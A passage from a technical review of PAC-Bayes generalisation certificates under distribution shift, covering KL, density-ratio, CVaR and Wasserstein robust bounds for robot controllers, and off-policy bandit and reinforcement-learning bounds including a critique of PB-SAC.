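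Someone still has to choose the distribution, and a toy example in the same review shows why the choice matters. A learner tries to find a hidden rectangle by testing whether points are inside it. If the learner tests only points within a certain square, a finer grid will locate the edges inside the square more precisely. But if the rectangle extends beyond the square, testing more points within the square won't show how far.

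## Control policies certified for a bounded change of environment

An operator may expect the deployment site to differ somewhat from the training environments. The tests of Farid and colleagues would detect a harmful change only after the robot had incurred losses. The operator could instead assume in advance that D′ lies within some distance of D and seek a certificate that covers every such D′. Majumdar and colleagues derive such a certificate in the same paper as their robot experiments.

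The operator has to supply the distance, because the training sample contains no information about it. More generally, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is usually impossible without information beyond the training sample.

### From D to D′ by way of the KL divergence

Majumdar and colleagues assume that KL(D′‖D), the divergence between two distributions over environments, is at most some number B. The bound still includes KL(Q‖P), the divergence between two distributions over policies.

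The proof of the ordinary bound used the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to pass from the prior P to the posterior Q. The robust version uses the same inequality a second time, to pass from D to D′. Write R′(Q) for the average risk under D′ of policies drawn from Q. Then

R′(Q) ≤ B + ln(average of exp(loss) under D and Q)

The average on the right no longer involves D′, but D is also unknown, so this average still has to be bounded from the training environments. Since the loss lies between 0 and 1, exp(loss) lies between 1 and e. The authors therefore work with (exp(loss) − 1)/(e − 1), which lies between 0 and 1, and apply the ordinary square-root bound to it. Undoing the rescaling gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

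R′(Q) ≤ B + ln(A + (e − 1)√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n))

where A is the average of exp(loss) over the n training environments and the policies in Q.

When the loss is 1 for failure and 0 for success, the rescaled loss equals the original loss, which simplifies the formula. If U is the ordinary square-root limit on the failure rate under D, the robust limit is B + ln(1 + (e − 1)U). For example, if U = 7% and B = 0.08, the robust limit is 19.4%.

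If B is zero, D′ equals D, so this version of the bound should still give a limit of 7%, but it gives 11.4%. This happens because the proof applies the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to the loss at one fixed scale. One could instead multiply the loss by any positive constant before applying the inequality and divide by it afterwards, and small constants work better for small shifts.

### The two-constraint program

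For the certificate they report, Majumdar and colleagues use a sharper method. They look for the largest q′ for which some q satisfies both

kl(r(Q)‖q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

kl(q′‖q) ≤ B

Here q stands for the unknown failure rate under D and q′ for the failure rate under D′. The first constraint is the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound. The second holds because summarising data can't increase the KL divergence between two distributions. If we record only whether the robot failed in each environment, the probability of recording a failure is R(Q) under D and R′(Q) under D′. The divergence between these two distributions of outcomes is kl(R′(Q)‖R(Q)), so it is at most KL(D′‖D), which is at most B.

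A larger q allows a larger q′, so the program can be solved by computing the ordinary certificate from the kl form, then finding the largest q′ whose kl from that certificate is at most B. An ordinary certificate of 7% becomes 19.2% when B is 0.08 and stays at 7% when B is zero. The second step involves no sampling, so one training sample supports the certificates for every value of B at once, with the same confidence.

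The second step can't be improved without assuming more about the shift. The warehouse robot, for example, fails whenever the floor is wet and never otherwise. If wet floors go from 5% of episodes to 50%, and nothing else changes, the divergence of D′ from D is 0.83 nats. For an original failure rate of 5% and B = 0.83, the limit is 50%, which is exactly the robot's new failure rate.

However, the limit rises steeply even for small shifts. An assumed shift of B = 0.01 raises it from 7% to 10.9%. For small B, the increase is roughly proportional to the square root of B, so halving B removes less than a third of the increase.

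When failures are counted as 0 or 1, the robust bound is an increasing function of the ordinary bound, so the same posterior minimises both. Assuming a shift of this kind therefore changes what we can certify about the robot, but not which posterior the trainer should choose.

### Obstacles of a different size

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on their simulated ground vehicle. Every cylinder in an environment had the same radius, between 0.10 and 1.10 metres, and only the distribution of this radius changed between training and deployment. Training used a beta distribution with parameters 0.8 and 1.25, which favours small radii, and deployment used a uniform distribution. This raised the average radius by 0.11 metres, about 41% of the vehicle's radius.

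The authors specified both distributions, so they could calculate the divergence exactly, and they used the result, 0.0819 nats, as B. They estimated the true failure rates from 100,000 environments.

| Training environments | Robust limit, any D′ within B | Estimated failure rate under the tested D′ | Ordinary limit under D | Estimated failure rate under D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 27.6% | 8.1% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
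| 1,000 | 23.8% | 8.0% | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| 5,000 | 19.7% | 8.2% | 7.0% | 5.4% |
| 10,000 | 18.5% | 8.0% | 6.6% | 5.6% |

The robust limits hold, but they are more than twice the actual failure rate under D′. More data would hardly lower them. Even if the trainer knew from unlimited environments that the failure rate under D was exactly 5.6%, the second constraint would give a limit of 17.0%, only about 1.5 percentage points below the limit for 10,000 environments. Beyond a few thousand environments, nearly all of the gap between the limit and the actual rate under D′ comes from B.

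Most of this gap comes from the range of shifts that the certificate covers. It has to hold for the worst D′ within 0.0819 nats, which would make every environment where the robot crashes about three times as likely and keep the relative probabilities of the other environments the same. The tested shift, a change in obstacle sizes, was also 0.0819 nats, but it was much less targeted at those crashes and raised the failure rate by only about two and a half percentage points.

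The paper also reports results for policies trained directly on environments from D′. The ordinary limit was 17.0% with 500 environments and 9.6% with 10,000. The limit with 500 was as good as the robust method could reach with unlimited environments from the original training distribution. If an operator can collect even a few hundred cases at the new site, doing so is likely to help more than enlarging the original training set.

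### Thirty radii instead of one

B is small in this experiment because all the obstacles in an environment share one radius. In the vehicle experiment described earlier, each environment had 20 to 40 cylinders, each with an independently drawn radius. Majumdar and colleagues don't compute a robust certificate for that case, but the arithmetic is simple.

KL divergence adds up over independent parts. If an environment has 30 cylinders with independent radii, and the distribution of each radius shifts from the same beta to the same uniform, the total divergence is 30 × 0.0819, or about 2.46 nats. The table shows how the second constraint then changes an ordinary certificate of 7%.

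| Independent radii per environment | B in nats | Robust limit from a 7% certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 19% |
| 5 | 0.41 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 55% |
| 20 | 1.64 | 80% |
| 30 | 2.46 | 97% |
| 33 or more | 2.70 or more | 100% |

In general the certificate becomes vacuous once B reaches ln(1/q), where q is the ordinary limit. For 7% this is 2.66 nats.

The new environments are not necessarily harder for the robot in the last rows than in the first, since the average radius increases by 0.11 metres in every row. The divergence is larger in the last rows because thirty independent radii are much stronger evidence than one shared radius of which distribution an environment came from. The KL divergence counts all differences between the distributions, but only some of them affect whether the robot crashes. Repainting all thirty cylinders in slightly different colours would also increase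 B, even for a robot that steers by distance alone.

One could fix this by describing each environment only by the features that affect the robot's loss, and computing B for those features. The proof still works because the loss depends on nothing else. But someone has to know which features these are, and colour may well be one of them if the robot uses a camera and a neural network.

The KL divergence can also be infinite, which happens whenever D′ gives positive probability to a set of cases that are impossible under D. Suppose one environment in a thousand at the new site contains a cylinder with a radius above 1.10 metres, and the rest come from D. The failure rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, but no finite B covers the change.

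A bound based on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under D and D′, would work better for this example. The risk of any policy rises by at most that distance, which is 0.001 here. Independent parts weaken this bound too, because the distance approaches its maximum of 1 as the distributions become easy to tell apart.

### Limits on the density ratio

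A different assumption is that no environment is more than 1/α times as likely under D′ as under D. This ratio of probabilities is the importance weight, and R′(Q) is the average under D of the weight times the loss. If the weight never exceeds 1/α, then

R′(Q) ≤ R(Q)/α

If the ratio is at most 2, an ordinary certificate of 7% becomes 14%. This limit is easier to calculate than the KL one, and it is tighter because the assumption is stronger. A ratio of at most 2 keeps the KL divergence at or below ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but knowing only that the divergence is within 0.69 nats would give a limit of 51%.

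The obstacle experiment shows how much stronger the assumption is. The training density falls to zero as the radius approaches 1.10 metres, but the deployment density does not. Their ratio passes 2 about 7 centimetres below the maximum radius and then grows without limit, so no finite limit on the density ratio covers this shift, even though it is only 0.08 nats. Independent factors are a problem here as well, because their ratios multiply. Thirty factors with ratios of up to 1.1 each can produce an overall ratio of 17.

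The density-ratio assumption can be interpreted using training cases alone. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average loss over the worst α fraction of these cases, such as the worst tenth when α = 0.1. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) builds on a known result that the CVaR equals the highest expected loss under any distribution whose density ratio to D is at most 1/α. An upper bound on the CVaR therefore also bounds the expected loss under every such distribution D′.

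The guarantee also covers parts of D, such as the rarely visited aisle where the robot in the earlier example always fails. Confining the robot to one aisle is a shift whose density ratio is one over that aisle's share of episodes. A certificate of 8.9% therefore implies a failure rate of at most 89% in an aisle that accounts for a tenth of episodes, but no limit below 100% in one that accounts for a hundredth.

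For a single policy whose loss is 0 or 1, the CVaR is R/α, capped at 1. CVaR is more informative for graded losses. Suppose a drone loses exactly a tenth of its flight on every course, so its average loss is 0.1. With a ratio of 2, the simple rule gives a limit of 0.2. But the drone's average loss stays at 0.1 however the courses are reweighted, so its CVaR is also 0.1.

Mhammedi and colleagues prove a PAC-Bayes bound for this quantity. Let Ĉ be the empirical CVaR, computed from the loss in each case averaged over Q. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the average CVaR of policies drawn from Q is at most

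Ĉ + √(27ĈK/(5αn)) + 2εĈ + 27K/(5αn)

Here K is KL(Q‖P) + ln(N/δ), ε is √(ln(N/δ)/(2αn)) + ln(N/δ)/(3αn), and N is log₂(n/α) rounded up. Outside the logarithm, the sample size n appears in the penalties only as αn, because only the worst α fraction of cases counts. If Ĉ is zero, only the last term remains, so the bound shrinks like 1/n, as the ordinary kl form does.

The CVaR bound has large constants, however. In the earlier example with fifty policies, 1,000 episodes and 50 failures, it gives about 33% at 95% confidence when the density ratio can be as high as 2. The simple rule of doubling the ordinary certificate of 8.9% gives 17.8%, and it is better for plain failure counts. The CVaR bound is useful for graded losses and large samples, where it approaches the CVaR itself and the simple rule may stay well above the CVaR.

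### Known groups in unknown proportions

*PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui et al., 2025) considers data that fall into known groups, such as episodes with wet floors and episodes with dry floors. It restricts how the groups can be reweighted by combining a density-ratio limit with a limit on a divergence such as KL. The robust risk is the highest average loss over all permitted reweightings.

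Their main bound for groups applies to a single policy h drawn from Q. It adds to the empirical robust risk the square root of

average over groups of (ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(2k√m/δ)) / (2αm)

where k is the number of groups and m is the number of cases in each group. (The paper replaces the first logarithm by zero when it is negative.) The average uses a set of reference weights for the groups. If these match the groups' shares of the sample, the quantity under the root is roughly proportional to k/(αn), so dividing the data more finely makes the bound looser.

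The divergence limit rules out some reweightings in the empirical robust risk but does not change the penalty. A KL limit has an effect only if it is below ln(1/α), because every reweighting with a ratio of at most 1/α already satisfies a limit of ln(1/α). Atbir and colleagues used that limit in additional experiments, so their combined measure there equals CVaR.

They trained small neural networks on several unbalanced classification datasets, treating each class as a group. One dataset was of oil spills in radar images, where 4% of the cases belong to the smaller class. As expected, larger values of α gave tighter bounds. They point out that α can't be chosen by minimising the bound, because the bound is always tightest at α = 1, which allows no shift. The values of α with the tightest bounds also rarely gave the best F-score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and false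 alarms.

A second bound in the paper treats each example as its own group, and is generally tighter than the bound of Mhammedi and colleagues in these experiments. However, it applies to the expected value of the empirical CVaR over new samples, which is never larger than the true CVaR and can be smaller. The comparison therefore somewhat overstates how tight the newer bound is as a guarantee for D′.

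The most practical way to estimate the size of a shift is to compare how common known groups of environments are in training and deployment. A warehouse operator may know from maintenance records that at most 10% of floors at the new site are wet, compared with 5% in training. This gives a ratio of at most 2 without estimating a density over floor plans. The certificate is then valid only if wet-floor episodes at the new site resemble those in training, and likewise for dry floors. If the water in training was a thin film and the new site has deep puddles, the certificate is invalid even if the proportions are right.

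### Distances between environments

KL divergence and density ratios do not reflect how similar two environments are. Suppose the floor's friction is exactly 0.50 in a simulator and exactly 0.51 in the real warehouse. No simulated episode could occur in the warehouse, so the KL divergence and the density ratio are both infinite, although the robot would probably behave almost identically in both. Simulators and real hardware often differ in this way.

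The Wasserstein distance takes into account how similar environments are. It is the smallest average distance one has to move the environments in one distribution to turn it into the other. In the friction example it is 0.01. Suppose the loss has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that changing the environment by a distance d changes the loss by at most Ld. If the training and deployment distributions are a Wasserstein distance ρ apart, the expected loss in deployment can then exceed the expected loss in training by at most ρL.

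In *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, Herceg and Antunes (2026) combine this argument with a PAC-Bayes bound. They assume that D′ lies within a Wasserstein distance ρ of D. For every posterior Q at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average over Q of the worst expected loss within that distance is at most

average over Q of (r(h) + ρL(h)) + √(2 S (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1))

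where L(h) is the Lipschitz constant for controller h. S is the average over Q of a number that measures how widely the controller's loss varies under D. The loss can be arbitrarily large, as long as very large losses are sufficiently rare.

Herceg and Antunes criticise the KL version for giving every controller the same constant penalty. This is accurate for the formula that adds B, but in the two-constraint program the extra risk depends on the policy, though only through its ordinary certificate. The Wasserstein penalty is smaller for controllers that react less to disturbances. Minimising the bound therefore favours less sensitive controllers, so the assumed shift can affect the design as well as the certificate.

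The paper calculates the Lipschitz constant L(h) for linear systems over a fixed number of steps. In such a system, a matrix that depends on the controller maps the whole sequence of disturbances to a sequence of positions, speeds and control inputs. The loss is the length of the weighted output, and L(h) is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a disturbance. A useful Lipschitz constant would be much harder to find for a robot with a camera and a neural network. The method of Majumdar and colleagues needs only the ability to simulate such a robot.

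The numerical example is a double integrator, a simple model in which the controller moves an object along a line by changing its speed, here over ten control steps. The initial state and the disturbances consist of 22 numbers in total, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. Herceg and Antunes set ρ = 0.08 and δ = 0.05, trained controllers with and without the Wasserstein penalty, and tested both on disturbances with a shifted mean.

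The average loss after the shift exceeded the ordinary bound at every sample size, but the robust bound held. The robust controller also had a lower loss under the shift than the ordinary controller, which supports the idea that the penalty improves the design.

The test shift was chosen to lie within the radius of 0.08, so the theorem predicts the robust bound's success. That success is little evidence about whether 0.08 would be a sensible radius for a real machine. The radius is large in this example, since a typical disturbance sequence has a length of about 0.094.

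In the same example, if the mean moves by the full 0.08 in any direction, the KL divergence is 0.08² / (2 × 0.02²) = 8 nats. A KL certificate covering 8 nats would be vacuous unless the ordinary failure limit were below about 0.03%. If each of k independent disturbances shifts by the same amount, the Wasserstein distance grows only in proportion to √k, while the KL divergence grows in proportion to k.

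### Failures that depend on a few millimetres

The main limitation of the Wasserstein approach for robot certificates is that failure counts are discontinuous. An arbitrarily small movement of a pillar can turn a near miss into a collision, raising the loss from 0 to 1. The loss therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant L, and the penalty ρL is infinite.

A designer can replace the failure count with a graded loss that is never below it. For example, the loss could be 1 for a collision and fall steadily to 0 as the robot's closest distance to an obstacle increases to 30 centimetres. An upper limit on this loss also limits the collision rate, though the loss counts some safe runs as partial failures. The closest distance must also change smoothly with the environment, and it may not. If moving a pillar slightly makes the robot pass it on the other side, the rest of the run can change completely.

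*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) bounds worst-case risk without a Lipschitz constant. The method starts with a curve showing the largest increase in loss that can result from moving any sampled case by at most t. It then takes the smallest concave function that lies above this curve and evaluates it at the allowed Wasserstein distance. When the loss counts failures, the bound depends on the margin, which is how far an environment must move before a robot that succeeded there fails. If the margin is at least 5 centimetres for every such environment in the sample, an average movement of 1 centimetre can turn at most a fifth of the cases into failures, so the bound on the failure rate rises by 20 percentage points.

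So the loss need not be smooth if there is a margin around every success. But the margin is a minimum over the sample, so a single near miss can make it almost zero. Chu's result is also not a PAC-Bayes bound, and it measures distance from the sampled cases rather than from D. To cover fresh cases from D, the allowed distance must include the distance between D and the sample. In general, that distance shrinks only like n^(−1/d) for a sample of n environments, each described by d numbers. With d = 22, it is only about a third smaller for a sample of 10,000 than for a sample of one. Herceg and Antunes avoid this slow rate by centring their set of distributions on D and accounting for sampling error in the PAC-Bayes term.

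### Choosing the size of the shift

In both control experiments, the researchers knew how large the shift was because they had created it. An operator at a real site has to determine its size some other way.

*Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020), which also uses a KL limit, estimates the size of the shift from differences between cities in the training data. This is reasonable if the next city differs from those cities no more than they differ from each other. To keep the estimate finite, the researchers first had to group the values of features such as year of birth. Grouping can reduce a KL divergence but not increase it, so the estimate may understate the shift if differences within a group affect the outcome.

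Samples from the new site would give more direct information, and unlabelled cases are often easy to collect. However, a finite sample cannot give an upper bound on the KL divergence without further assumptions. If one case in a million at the new site is impossible under D, the divergence is infinite, but a sample of a few thousand will almost certainly contain no such case.

Li and colleagues bound the excess loss under a particular D′ for methods that minimise the worst loss within a Wasserstein radius. A larger radius allows for more change and so is more likely to include D′, but it also increases the loss from guarding against shifts that never occur. Li and colleagues note that most earlier theory lets the radius shrink to zero as the sample grows. This treats robustness as protection against overfitting and offers little help with a shift that remains however much data one collects.

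They compare this approach with robust satisficing, which doesn't require a radius. Instead, the designer sets an acceptable level of loss, and the method finds the decision whose loss rises above that level most slowly as the distribution shifts. Their results favour the radius method when the designer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can do better when the designer knows the direction but has badly underestimated the size. In an inventory problem where demand was expected to rise by an uncertain amount, robust satisficing had lower total costs when early orders were cheap and the rise was greatly underestimated.

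Another approach is to report how large a shift the system can tolerate. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) defines a system's stability as the smallest KL shift that makes its performance worse than a chosen threshold. The two-constraint program gives a conservative value for it. If a robot has an ordinary certificate of 7% and the operator can accept a failure rate of 20%, the tolerable shift is kl(0.20‖0.07), or about 0.09 nats. The operator no longer has to guess B before computing the certificate, but still has to judge whether the new site is within 0.09 nats of the training distribution. The obstacle shift is within this limit if all the cylinders share one radius, but exceeds it if there are two independent radii.

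## Agents trained on data logged by another policy

An operator who relies on a bounded-shift certificate has to judge from outside evidence how far D′ lies from D. But a company can calculate the shift in the common case where it wants to certify a new policy using records of its current system's decisions and their outcomes. The current system is the behaviour policy, and the company knows how likely it was to take each action. The new policy would face the same situations but act differently, so the two policies' action probabilities determine the whole shift.

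Researchers call this off-policy learning. In its simplest form, the contextual bandit, each episode is a single decision. The system observes a context, takes an action and receives a reward. The log doesn't show what a different action would have earned.

### Weighting a single decision

Suppose the warehouse robot comes to a junction in each episode. The behaviour policy turns left 90% of the time and right 10%, while the new policy would turn left 20% and right 80%. D is the distribution of logged cases, each consisting of a context, an action and a reward. D′ is the distribution of cases that the new policy would produce.

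The importance weight is again the ratio of a case's probabilities under D′ and D. Each of these is the probability of the context, times the probability of the action in that context, times the probability of the reward given both. The policy affects only the middle factor, so the other two cancel, leaving

w = π(a|x) / b(a|x)

where π(a|x) is the new policy's probability of taking action a in context x, and b(a|x) is the behaviour policy's. A right turn has weight 8 and a left turn has weight 2/9.

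The average of the logged rewards, each multiplied by its weight, estimates the new policy's success rate. If 1,000 logged episodes contain 900 left turns, of which 810 succeeded, and 100 right turns, of which 95 succeeded, the estimate is (810 × 2/9 + 95 × 8)/1,000, or 94%. The behaviour policy succeeded in 90.5% of episodes.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible logs equals the new policy's true success rate, because the probability b(a|x) that an action enters the log cancels the b(a|x) in the weight. The cancellation fails if the new policy might take an action that the behaviour policy never takes. For example, weighting can't recover information about the right-hand route from a log with no right turns.

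Even an unbiased estimate can be very noisy. If the log happened to contain 110 right turns instead of 100, the estimated success rate would be 101%. The standard error in this example is about 7.2 percentage points, compared with 0.75 for 1,000 runs of the new policy. The 1,000 logged episodes therefore give an estimate about as precise as eleven runs of the new policy would.

Most of this noise comes from the varying number of right turns. One way to reduce it is to subtract a constant from every reward before weighting and add it back afterwards. With a constant of 0.5, the standard error falls to 3.8 points.

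Another remedy is clipping, which limits the weights. If we replace any b(a|x) below 0.2 by 0.2, the weight of a right turn falls from 8 to 4. The estimate varies less, but its expected value falls from 94% to 56%. According to the survey *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022), bounds for importance-weighted rewards get weaker as the largest possible weight increases, which is why we clip despite this bias. The clipping level must not depend on the logged data.

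Clipping lowers the estimated success rate, so a lower bound based on the clipped estimate is still valid. But clipping also lowers the estimated failure rate, from 6% to 4% in this example, so an upper bound based on that estimate could be too low. The work described below therefore uses rewards, written as costs between −1 and 0, rather than failure counts.

### From weighted rewards to a certificate

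*PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin, 2022) applies PAC-Bayes by treating a policy as a distribution Q over deterministic rules. The probability of an action is the probability that a rule drawn from Q would choose it. The paper shows that any policy can take this form. If the agent draws a new rule for each decision, the average performance of rules drawn from Q is exactly the performance of the deployed policy.

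The natural prior P is the behaviour policy, because the company fixed it before collecting the log. KL(Q‖P) measures how far the new policy departs from the current one. With this prior, it also limits the shift in the data. Rules drawn from P and Q are turned into actions in the same way, which can't increase the KL divergence, so KL(D′‖D) is at most KL(Q‖P) for a single decision. In the junction example, where the only rules are "always left" and "always right", both divergences are 1.36 nats.

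London and Sandler adapted McAllester's bound to clipped weights in 2019. The penalty in their bound is roughly proportional to √(KL(Q‖P)/n) divided by the smallest behaviour probability that clipping allows. If that probability is 0.1, the penalty is ten times as large as it would be without weighting. They used the bound to motivate a training method that keeps the new policy's parameters close to those of the behaviour policy. But they replaced the bound's penalty with one whose strength the trainer tunes on separate data, so minimising their objective doesn't provide a guarantee.

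Sakhi and colleagues instead minimise a valid bound and deploy the new policy only if its guaranteed reward exceeds the current policy's reward. Otherwise, the company keeps the current policy and collects more data. They tested this rule on four classification datasets with behaviour policies ranging from nearly random to sharply peaked. London and Sandler's bound never guaranteed an improvement. A bound based on Catoni's guaranteed one in most cases, and a bound that also subtracted 0.5 from the rewards guaranteed one in every case.

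A later method smooths the weighted rewards instead of cutting them off. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior Q at once, the expected reward V(Q) satisfies

V(Q) ≥ (1/n) × sum over cases of (π(a|x)/λ) ln(1 + λr/b(a|x)) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(λn)

where r is the logged reward and the trainer fixes λ in advance. For small λ, each term in the sum is close to the ordinary weighted reward. When b(a|x) is very small, the logarithm prevents one case from dominating the estimate. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, prove this bound with the same three steps as the ordinary theorem.

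For a fixed rule with expected reward V, each case contributes a factor (1 + λwr)/(1 + λV), which has expected value 1 because wr has expected value V. The cases are independent, so the product of all n factors also has expected value 1. This exponential moment of 1 replaces the 2√n in the ordinary bound. The proof still assumes that the log is an i.i.d. sample from D, but the guarantee is for the new policy under D′.

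The table compares these bounds for the junction example at 95% confidence, with no clipping and λ = 1/√n.

| Evidence | Bound | Guaranteed success rate of the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 logged episodes | McAllester's form, as in London and Sandler | none (vacuous) |
| 1,000 logged episodes | Catoni's form | 60% |
| 1,000 logged episodes | Logarithmic smoothing | 70% |
| 1,000 runs of the new policy | Held-out bound, kl form | 92% |

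Even the best bound from the log is well below the current policy's 90.5%. Proving an improvement would take more than 50,000 logged episodes in the same proportions, but only about 370 direct runs of the new policy. However, using the log avoids having to run an unproven policy to get the guarantee.

### How tight the bounds are in experiments

Sakhi and colleagues tested logarithmic smoothing on four image datasets. Each context was an image, each action was a label, and the log recorded a reward only for the chosen label. They trained behaviour policies on 5% of the training images and used them to generate 200 logs from the rest. They measured improvement as a share of the gap between the behaviour policy and a perfect one. On average, the bound guaranteed an improvement of 26.3%, and the actual improvement was 36.8%.

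They also tested how well each method chose among four policies: the current one, an ideal one and two learned from the log. Choosing by the ordinary importance-weighted estimate gave a policy worse than the current one in 11 of 110 trials. Choosing by the new lower bound never did, and it found the best policy in 86 trials, compared with 75 for the ordinary estimate. The ordinary estimate tends to favour policies whose high scores come from a few lucky, heavily weighted cases, and the bound gives those cases less influence.

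These experiments satisfied the theorem's assumptions by design, because the researchers generated the logs themselves and knew the behaviour probabilities exactly. A company's records may be less accurate, and the confidence level doesn't cover errors in them. For example, if the robot's log gave the probability of a right turn as 8% instead of 10%, the estimated success rate of the new policy would rise from 94% to 113%.

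### When weights multiply

A robot usually makes many decisions in an episode, and each affects what it sees next. The importance weight of an episode is the product of the ratios π(a|x)/b(a|x) over all its steps. The probabilities of the environment's responses still cancel if the environment would respond to each action as it did when the log was made.

Suppose the new policy is deterministic, and at every step the behaviour policy has a probability of 1/1.05, or about 95%, of taking the same action. The importance ratio is then 1.05 whenever they agree. A 200-step episode has a weight of 1.05^200, or about 17,000, if they agree at every step, and zero otherwise.

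The behaviour policy produces such an episode about once in 17,000 attempts. A log of 1,000 episodes has a 94% chance of containing none, in which case the estimated reward is zero. Clipping the weights at 100 would prevent the occasional enormous estimate but reduce the average estimate to 0.6% of the true value. Over whole episodes, the divergence of D′ from D is 9.8 nats, even though the policies look similar at each step. That divergence is too large for the KL certificates in the previous section unless the ordinary failure limit is below 0.006%.

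*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys guarantees that depend on how well the logged data cover the states the new policy would visit. Poor coverage increases the amount of data needed, even when the problem is otherwise simple. If the coverage measure is infinite, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

### The PB-SAC theorem

Zitouni and colleagues apply PAC-Bayes to soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains an actor, which chooses actions, and critics, which predict future rewards. In their version, PB-SAC, the posterior is a Gaussian distribution over the actor's weights. Every 20,000 training steps, the algorithm records new episodes using the policy at the posterior's centre. It then uses importance weighting to estimate the returns of other policies drawn from the posterior. Because those policies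 are usually close to the one that recorded the episodes, the importance weights are less extreme than they would be with an old log.

The return of a rollout is the sum of its rewards, with each step's reward multiplied by a further factor of γ, the discount factor. Let T be the number of rollouts, H the number of steps in each, and r_max the highest reward per step. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior Q at once,

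V(Q) ≥ V̂(Q) − √( r_max² × (1 − γ^(2H))/(T(1 − γ²)) × τ × (KL(Q‖P) + ln(√2/δ)) )

where V(Q) is the expected return and V̂(Q) is its importance-weighted estimate.

The fraction with γ comes from bounding how much a change at one step can affect the estimate. Changing the reward at step h changes the return by at most γ^(h−1) r_max, and the theorem sums the squares of these bounds. The factor τ accounts for dependence between steps. It is based on the mixing time, the number of steps after which the current state is almost independent of the starting state. The exact definition multiplies the mixing time by a factor of at least 4, so τ is at least 4.

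Fard and Pineau published an earlier PAC-Bayes approach to reinforcement learning in 2010 and extended it with Szepesvári in 2011. The 2011 bound relied on the Bellman error, which is the mismatch between a state's predicted value and the immediate reward plus the discounted predicted value of the next state. Small Bellman errors can accumulate into a large error in the predicted return. According to Zitouni and colleagues, the amount of data needed therefore grew like 1/(1 − γ)⁴. PB-SAC bounds the return directly, and the amount of data needed grows like 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, these factors are 100 million and 100.

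The penalty can still be large. PB-SAC uses γ = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and 100 rollouts of 500 steps. The table gives the resulting penalty as a share of the highest possible discounted return. The last row is based on treating each rollout as a single case instead of on the mixing-time argument.

| Treatment of dependence | KL(Q‖P) = 0 | KL(Q‖P) = 10 | KL(Q‖P) = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 4 | 2% | 5% | 14% |
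| τ = 100 | 12% | 25% | 72% |
| τ = 1,000 | 37% | 80% | over 100% |
| Each rollout as one case | 16% | 36% | over 100% |

These figures are slightly optimistic, because PB-SAC uses some of the rollouts to adjust the posterior and only the rest to compute the bound.

### Certified and empirical return on four tasks

Zitouni and colleagues trained PB-SAC for a million steps on each of four tasks in which a simulated body learns to move forward in the MuJoCo physics simulator: HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. They plotted the certified return, the lower limit from the theorem, alongside the empirical return. On HalfCheetah, the certificate became informative within 100,000 steps and then rose as the policy improved. The gap between the curves widened between 100,000 and 200,000 steps, when performance was unstable. The pattern was similar on the other tasks, and PB-SAC performed about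 as well as ordinary SAC.

They describe the certified return as a deployment certificate and treat a small gap between it and the empirical return as evidence that the empirical return will carry over to new episodes. If the theorem's assumptions hold, this is right for new episodes in the same simulator.

Because of discounting, a high certified return also implies little about whether a robot would stay upright for long. One that falls over after 400 steps loses less than 2% of the highest possible discounted return, since γ^400 is about 0.018.

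### Which premises the proof covers

PB-SAC moves its prior towards the posterior during training to keep the KL term small. At first, each update moves the prior's centre 99% of the way. The bound is valid only if the prior doesn't depend on the rollouts used to compute the bound. PB-SAC meets this condition by collecting new rollouts for each certificate after the last update to the prior, so the proof allows the prior to move as long as we consider each certificate separately.

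Over a million steps, the algorithm computes about fifty certificates, each with 90% confidence. On average, up to five could be false. Each certificate would need δ = 0.002 for 90% confidence in all fifty at once.

The algorithm also splits each set of new rollouts, using one part to adjust the posterior and the other to compute the bound. The posterior is therefore fixed before the second part is used, so a held-out bound with no KL term would be valid. In a simulator, the trainer could also run policies drawn from Q directly, which would remove the need for importance weights. With 100 such rollouts, Hoeffding's inequality gives a penalty of 11% of the highest possible return at 90% confidence, whatever the mixing time.

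The paper proves that clipping the importance weights is safe when returns are never negative, for the same reason as in the junction example. The implementation instead standardises the logarithms of the weights and rescales the results to add up to one. Zitouni and colleagues say that this is conservative in the same way, but the proof for clipping requires that no weight increases, and rescaling can increase weights. For example, if every rollout in the sample had a true weight of 0.1, rescaling would weight them all equally and give the plain average return, which is ten times the correct importance-weighted estimate.

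Even when clipped, the weights also violate the theorem's assumption that a change at step h affects the estimate only through discounted rewards from that step onwards. A rollout's weight depends on all of its actions and multiplies all of its rewards, so changing only the last action could raise the weight from 0.5 to 1 and double the contribution of every earlier reward. For the last of 500 steps, the proof allows the weighted return to change by less than 1% of r_max, but the actual change could be almost 50 times r_max. The paper's assumption that weighted rewards stay between 0 and r_max doesn't rule this out. The theorem's penalty is therefore justified for unweighted returns but not for the weighted returns that PB-SAC uses.

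Treating each rollout as one case, as Majumdar and colleagues did with whole environments, avoids this problem. The proof then needs only independent rollouts and a fixed maximum for the weighted return. The resulting bound doesn't involve the mixing time, and for these settings its penalty is smaller whenever τ is above about 200. The amount of data needed grows like 1/(1 − γ)², still much more slowly than in the 2011 bound.

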